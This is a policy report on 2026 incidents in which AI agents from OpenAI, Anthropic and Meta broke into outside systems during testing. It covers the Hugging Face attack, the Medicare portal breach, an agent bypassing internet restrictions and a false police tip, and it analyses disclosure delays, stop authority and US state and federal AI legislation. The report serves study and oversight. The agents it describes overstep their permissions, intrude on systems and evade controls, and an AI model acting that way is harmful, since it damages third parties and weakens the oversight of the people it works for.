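Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could tell the police that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So from 16 to 21 July, the public knew about the attack but not who was responsible. Investigators might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, but OpenAI's own admission came much sooner.

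The damage seems to have been limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, though nobody could have known during the attack that they would take so little. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself. Greg Brockman avoided reporters' questions on 23 July. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It later brought in METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI systems, to assess the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cautioned that METR's review would be brief and answer a set list of questions, and that METR had said it was not investigating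 every cause. The reviewers gave the public an account that OpenAI had not written, but they began work after the break-ins and had no authority over what the company did next.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

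In November, the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. The dates are in Australian time, so the first falls on 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
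| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
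| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | 109 |

OpenAI did not know about its agent's Medicare breach for up to 54 days, and found out only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of past runs. It then did not tell the Australian government for at least another 29 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach two weeks before the company published its findings about Hugging Face on 26 August, but Australians learned nothing about it for another month.

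Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts first. Waiting a few days for that reason is reasonable, since a hasty warning can be wrong and a public one can point other attackers to the flaw. It does not justify a month's silence, because OpenAI could have warned the agency privately and sent details later. Kwon accepted this and said the company had learned to notify people "even with partial information".

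The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. A legal duty to report to one named office would have shortened both these delays and OpenAI's own.

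OpenAI could have stopped the agent on 19 June, but nobody there noticed what it was doing. Services Australia could repair its portal once it knew of the flaw. No Australian body could have ordered a company in California to halt a test, and by September the test had almost certainly ended. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

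### What Australia's parliament could do

The committee questioned Kwon in Sydney less than two weeks after the public learned of the breach. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

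*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts people as accountable if others can observe their conduct, make them justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences for a poor justification. By December, Australia had done the first two, though late and with the company's cooperation, but had imposed no consequences. The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting.

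Ministers also want American AI companies to invest in Australia, which gives them a reason to be lenient, as California had when it agreed terms with OpenAI. This does not seem to have prevented a fairly thorough inquiry, perhaps because Medicare is so popular with voters.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic announced that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest breach may have gone unreported for three months or more. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the three breaches by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, and later found a fourth. The models had been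 working in a test environment run by another company.

Anthropic's staff could have stopped these tests, and the company running the environment could presumably have cut off access to it. Neither seems to have realised in time that the models had reached real organisations. Anthropic later halted outside cybersecurity evaluations on its own initiative, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

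In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during tests. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites and one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

### Inquiries in Washington and the states

Congress learned of the Hugging Face attack from the two companies' public statements. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman with concern that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing, which Altman could have refused because the letter was not a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry in September,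 according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Alabama was quicker to compel OpenAI to provide information. In the last week of August, its attorney general subpoenaed the company about the attack, and attorneys general elsewhere asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). It subpoenaed both companies on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack, and confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic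 subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International). It reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath.

The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so when they failed to protect customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. But consumer law is a poor fit for these incidents, because the victims were other organisations and nobody had yet bought the agents. The FTC may find it easier to show that a company exaggerated its safety to customers than that it should have stopped a test. Either way, it could act only afterwards, because it has no role in approving tests.

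Ferguson also belongs to a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget, is aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. He could pursue both goals, but they would conflict if a penalty slowed OpenAI.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day the FTC sent its subpoenas. Their case concerns ChatGPT's effects on young people's safety and mental health, not the break-ins.

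No penalty or binding order appears to have followed the break-ins by early December. The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Some House members of both parties have formed a caucus to assess AI failures quickly and inform Congress, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to give it information.

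The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. If a law defined "deployment" only as release to customers, that authority would not have covered any of the tests in which these break-ins happened.

### Pauses that the companies chose

Companies made the decisions that stopped work in 2026. OpenAI deactivated the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

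The company also changed its rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call let a test continue although nobody understood what the alert meant. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the test if the alert had been rated among the most severe. But OpenAI alone decides how severe an alert is, and it could withdraw the rule without asking anyone.

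Despite these measures, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

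OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue when it made these decisions, and it deserves credit for them. Its disclosures led Anthropic to search its own records, and organisations that did not know an agent had been inside their systems received warnings. OpenAI also told software makers about flaws its agents had exploited, so that the makers could fix them. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to look for further incidents, a search that no regulator had the staff or records to do itself.

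A company that pauses training also decides when it is safe to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Its judgment may be sound, but outsiders who disagreed would have no formal way to extend the pause.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that commitment and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The collective-action problem is a serious argument for the change, and Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. But a promise that a company can rewrite when competition makes it hard to keep gives the public little protection in the situation it was meant for.

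### Inspecting a company and stopping it

As part of his September 2026 proposal for slowing the industry, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. A voluntary White House accord reached later that month also provides for outside auditors.

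Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish three powers that different people hold: the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. An evaluator who can read every log and publish a warning has only the ability to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues say control requires people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to do so.

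Amodei took bank supervision as his model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things his plan omits. A bank cannot withhold its supervisors' pay when it dislikes their findings. Supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning and then an order, through steps that everyone knows in advance. They can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see, no frontier developer had named anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

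One proposal is for a supervisor paid by the developers through a common fund, whom no single company could dismiss. The supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The two incidents at OpenAI suggest how much an employee's access and the authority to stop a test would each have helped. An evaluator with an employee's access might have learned of the May observations or the June alert, but might still have missed their importance, as OpenAI's own staff did. An evaluator who saw the danger on 27 June would have had to persuade the people who had just decided to let the test continue. A supervisor with the authority to stop the test would have had two weeks to do so before the attack.

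In the Medicare case, access to OpenAI's records would have helped more than the authority to stop a test. The agent had left the portal long before OpenAI found the breach, so stopping a test at that point would have achieved nothing. An evaluator who saw the security team's record in August and was free to contact the victim could have alerted Services Australia about four weeks sooner. Whether the promised evaluators may warn third parties without the company's consent is therefore nearly as important as whether they can stop a run.

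*Who Can Say No?* has some weaknesses as a guide. Three of its writers disclose that they work on decision-review tools of the kind it recommends. Its remark that outsiders can usually ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything is true of internal tests but too strong for releases, because the Commerce Department interrupted the release of Fable 5. It also draws many examples from banking and aviation, where inspectors understand the product better than anyone yet understands a frontier model. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a supervisor would depend on the developer for information and expertise. A supervisor who set the threshold for a stop too low would also halt safe work.

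Authority alone would not be enough either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concern for years. It never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to report whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop them. OpenAI's safety committee could answer this better than most, given the two delays Kolter described.

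A developer could sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, without waiting for Congress. In banking, for example, before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks submitted to examination by their own clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member. Laws later took over that role. Legislators might also learn from a contract which powers a supervisor needs. But the supervisor would answer to a private body, so voters would have no more control over it than they have over Anthropic's trustees. Rosenbacke and colleagues also accept that a contract is weakest when stopping would cause the greatest loss, because a company facing the loss of years of work could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They conclude that lasting supervision of the most powerful systems will need a law, with licences and penalties for companies that would never have signed a contract.

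## State AI laws, federal preemption and the White House accord

American legislators began trying to regulate frontier developers two years before the break-ins. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a court stop the release of a dangerous model, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. New York and Illinois also passed laws. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want a single federal standard to replace these state laws, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. In September, six companies signed an unenforceable one-page accord with the president.

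### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut the model down promptly and a written safety protocol that described when the developer would do so.

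The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The ban would also have covered internal use, except for training and reasonable testing. California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against the release, with the developer's full protocol and a yearly outside audit as evidence. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers and be able to cut them off.

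Legislators "overwhelmingly passed" the bill, according to Michigan Public (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not accept that the state should leave the matter to Washington.

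Newsom's point about small models was reasonable, but it was probably not his whole objection. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues, so it focuses even more on the biggest developers. He may have accepted a crude threshold in that law because it required only disclosure, so a mistake would do a company little harm. Wiener responded to the veto by saying that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

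### What SB 53 requires

Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice on a replacement. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the vetoed bill with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

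| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| What they must publish | A safety protocol and a yearly outside audit, both with redactions | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model |
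| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if the incident puts lives in imminent danger |
| Internal deployment | No use beyond training and testing if the risk is unreasonable | A confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
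| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Who could stop a release | A court, at the attorney general's request | Nobody |

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which is tiny for the companies it covers. It applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is always less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum penalty is about 0.0015% of annual revenue, or roughly eight minutes' worth. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first serious violation and $300 million for the next.

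SB 53 limits the penalty for each violation, so penalties can add up. A lawsuit by the attorney general could also bring a company's internal documents into court, which may worry its executives more than the fine. But a developer that stood to gain billions from an early release would have little financial reason to obey.

SB 53 gives California some useful powers. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. The developer may drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it revised its safety policy and removed its pledge to pause, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them.

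The duty to report incidents is narrow. It applies only if someone dies or is injured after a model escapes control or someone gains unauthorised access to it, if one of the catastrophes listed in the law occurs, or if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had used that kind of deception, and whether they did is debatable. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more clearly, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

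The public learns little from these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law, and starting in 2027 the emergency office will publish only a yearly summary that does not name the companies. Officials may share a report with legislators, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 helps the state learn about dangers in time but does not give it the power to stop them.

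### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The bill as passed required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, one-fifth of the time California allows, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that, according to her office, kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

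A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, so New York's law, like California's, relies mainly on disclosure. The more important difference is that New York requires companies to report incidents within three days, rather than California's fifteen. Officials may still be able to warn other organisations after three days, but the harm will often be complete after fifteen.

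Illinois added a third law on frontier safety, SB 315. By June 2026, members of Congress drafting a federal bill were treating the three states' laws as a group that a national statute should replace.

### How companies changed the Californian bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the matter. Elon Musk said the state should probably pass it. Anthropic had asked for changes, and Wiener amended the bill that month, saying he had addressed the company's core concerns. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous" (quoted in West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024).

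Wiener's statement is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the text. The evidence that companies caused the veto is weaker. Newsom gave reasons that overlapped with the industry's, and he chose an opponent of the bill as an adviser. But some academics and Democratic politicians also opposed the bill, so he could have reached the same view without any company's influence.

SB 53 left a clearer record. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including these:

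- They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, although the governor's own advisers had stressed independent evaluation.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had actually caused harm.
- They removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers, which left outside auditors and testers without them.
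- They made companies' assessments of the risks of internal deployment confidential.

The legislature's own staff explained why the text had changed, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. The opponents on record were mostly trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

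These groups did not get everything they wanted. Three of them argued in a joint letter that the law should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size, but legislators had just raised the revenue threshold. The groups also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before a penalty, which the final law does not provide. They called quarterly reports on internal deployment unnecessary, but the requirement stayed. Legislators may therefore have made some of the cuts to satisfy other opponents, or because they guessed that Newsom would not sign the bill otherwise. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0 and the final one 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

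Anthropic was the only leading AI developer in the committee's register of positions on SB 53, and it supported the bill. The register doesn't show what the others thought, since companies often leave opposition to their trade associations. Anthropic wrote that the bill would turn practices it already followed into legal duties and would stop competition from tempting developers to abandon them. This is a sensible answer to the collective-action problem, but it also means that the law required little of Anthropic beyond what it already did.

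### Washington's attempts at preemption

Normally, only Congress or an agency using power Congress has given it can displace a state law. The administration and its allies have tried several ways of displacing state AI laws since 2025.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of a large budget bill | None, because the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |
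| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | No direct effect, but it told the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatened some states' broadband grants |
| 12 February 2026 | A White House letter opposing Utah's HB 286 | The bill died |
| 20 March 2026 | A White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without an act of Congress |
| 1 July 2026 | A draft FTC statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | None while it remained a draft |
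| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Would bar new state duties in three areas if it passed |

The moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to approve it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it in *The New York Times*, calling ten years far too long for a technology that changes so fast. Only one of the 100 senators voted to keep it. If the *Financial Times* report was right, the vote shows that even four of the richest companies in the world do not always get their way in Congress, although a shorter freeze, or one with federal safeguards attached, might have done better.

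President Trump then acted alone, through an executive order. It created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right that the order repeals no state law, but a state may still change its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its grants.

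Colorado may have weakened its broad AI Act of 2024 in response to lawsuits. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice. No court had ruled on either suit. Butler's group objected that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, but Colorado might well have weakened the law anyway, since Polis had signed it with public reservations and legislators had already postponed it in 2025.

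In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Utah's HB 286

The Republican White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had once worked in sales at Google. The bill proposed duties similar to those in California's SB 53. Developers with at least $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Like SB 53, the bill would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use, which SB 53 does not.

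The White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith writes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. Both accounts could be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that the leadership will not bring to a vote.

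The letter probably mattered, because it went to the senator with the most influence over which bills reached the floor. But it is evidence of the administration's influence, not any company's. The largest developers already had similar duties in California, so the extra burden on them would have been small. The White House called the bill unfixable, which suggests that it objected to a state making such rules at all.

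Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. Many factors can decide a local primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft they published on 4 June 2026. The draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, and replaced them with federal duties.

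The federal duties resembled California's. They too applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a catastrophic risk was again defined as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage. But a developer could be liable for up to $1 million per day of violation. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, nearly three-quarters of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and about half a percent of Anthropic's.

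Trahan's office argued that Washington could apply such standards better, and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned the existing minimum into a "federal ceiling". Under the draft, states could not have responded to a new danger even if Congress failed to act. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state laws, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

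Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the three areas at the core of SB 53, RAISE and HB 286. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the executive a power that none of the Californian bills did. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An official could therefore halt a test inside a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar authority to stop AI systems.

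The power would have two weaknesses. First, an official would have to learn of the danger while it was still imminent, and in June 2026 OpenAI's own staff did not understand the alert they received. Second, the president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and a federal court has already found that this administration punished a developer for criticising it. A company facing such an order would need a quick appeal to a judge.

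On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the preemption clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

It is unclear what persuaded her. Campaigners and state legislators had asked for something like this since June, and the July bill had already moved towards their position. But the outline came 16 days after an election in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made Republican support less necessary in the House. She may have used the criticism to decide what to change, and the election may have given her the votes to try it. The industry had also been unenthusiastic about the bill before the change, and CCIA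 was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office circulated in July.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

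1. Monitor what its models can do, during training as well as deployment, and ensure that they do not break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to confirm that those controls work and to see that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. These steps are sensible and cover more than a rule about releases would, which matters because the 2026 break-ins all began in training or testing. An outside evaluator could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to report.

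Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Congress did not pass it, so no agency has a duty to enforce it and no court can fine a company for ignoring it. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each auditor's findings go to a committee of the audited company's own board. At Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the directors on that committee would depend for their seats on the votes of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who signed the accord as heads of those companies.

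Trump did not present the accord as regulation. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him as saying he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accept in the text that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which leaves room for Congress to legislate.

Existing law might make some of the promises enforceable indirectly. For example, a developer that advertised audits it had never commissioned could face an FTC suit for deception. If a large developer wrote the four steps into the framework that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it failed to follow them. A federal law that preempted SB 53 without replacing it would remove that state penalty.

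### One national standard or several state laws

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues for a single standard because states may define AI products differently and their rules can conflict. Some online safety laws, for example, require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. He fears that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs, and that some services would withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

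There are also public-interest reasons to prefer a national law. A dangerous model would not stay within one state, and federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials lack. California's legislators answer only to Californians, yet their decisions affect models used across the country. Even Anthropic, when it supported SB 53, wrote that the federal government would ideally handle frontier safety.

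The industry's best-known figure, a 2025 estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, adds little to the case for preemption. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Most businesses would care about some of those, but very few concern frontier developers. The main duties in SB 53 do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the argument about small businesses is a poor reason to preempt that law.

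Fiefia argues the opposite, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different rules and give Congress examples to build on. This has already happened to some extent, since Obernolte and Trahan's draft used much the same thresholds and definitions as SB 53. States can also act sooner than Congress, and Fiefia said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI." California took a year to replace a vetoed bill, while Congress has spent longer than that debating whether to block state AI laws.

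The comparison of states to laboratories works less well for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. If one state required audits and another did not, nobody could learn much by comparing their disasters, because disasters should be rare. The states have also copied one another more than they have experimented. Their laws are probably more useful as a safeguard in case Congress does nothing or a federal agency leaves its statute unused, as happened when the government waited sixteen years to use the Sherman Act against Standard Oil. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states.

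Floor preemption is meant to combine the two by guaranteeing a national minimum. Companies would still face different rules in states that went further, so Schruers would not get the uniformity he wants. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective, which is difficult when one law has a shorter deadline and the other has stricter audits. Butler thinks a strong enough federal law would solve most of these problems, because states would have less reason to add to it and courts could resolve direct conflicts in the usual way.

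Under SB 53, a developer can comply with California's incident-reporting rule by following a federal one, if the state's emergency office finds the federal rule at least as strict. The company would then file one report instead of two, and California would keep its own rule in case the federal one lapsed.

None of this is likely to become law soon. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Wiener will join the House in January, but Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

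## AI money and voters in the 2026 midterm elections

Congress had still not decided whether a federal law should override state AI laws when Americans voted on 3 November 2026 for the whole House of Representatives and 35 Senate seats. AI companies, executives and investors therefore had a strong interest in who won, and they funded two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wanted light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic backs, wanted stricter rules. Most of the candidates each network supported won, but many of them would have won without the money.

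### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. The network wanted Congress to adopt one set of light national rules that would override state laws. It had an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, so it could have allies whichever party won.

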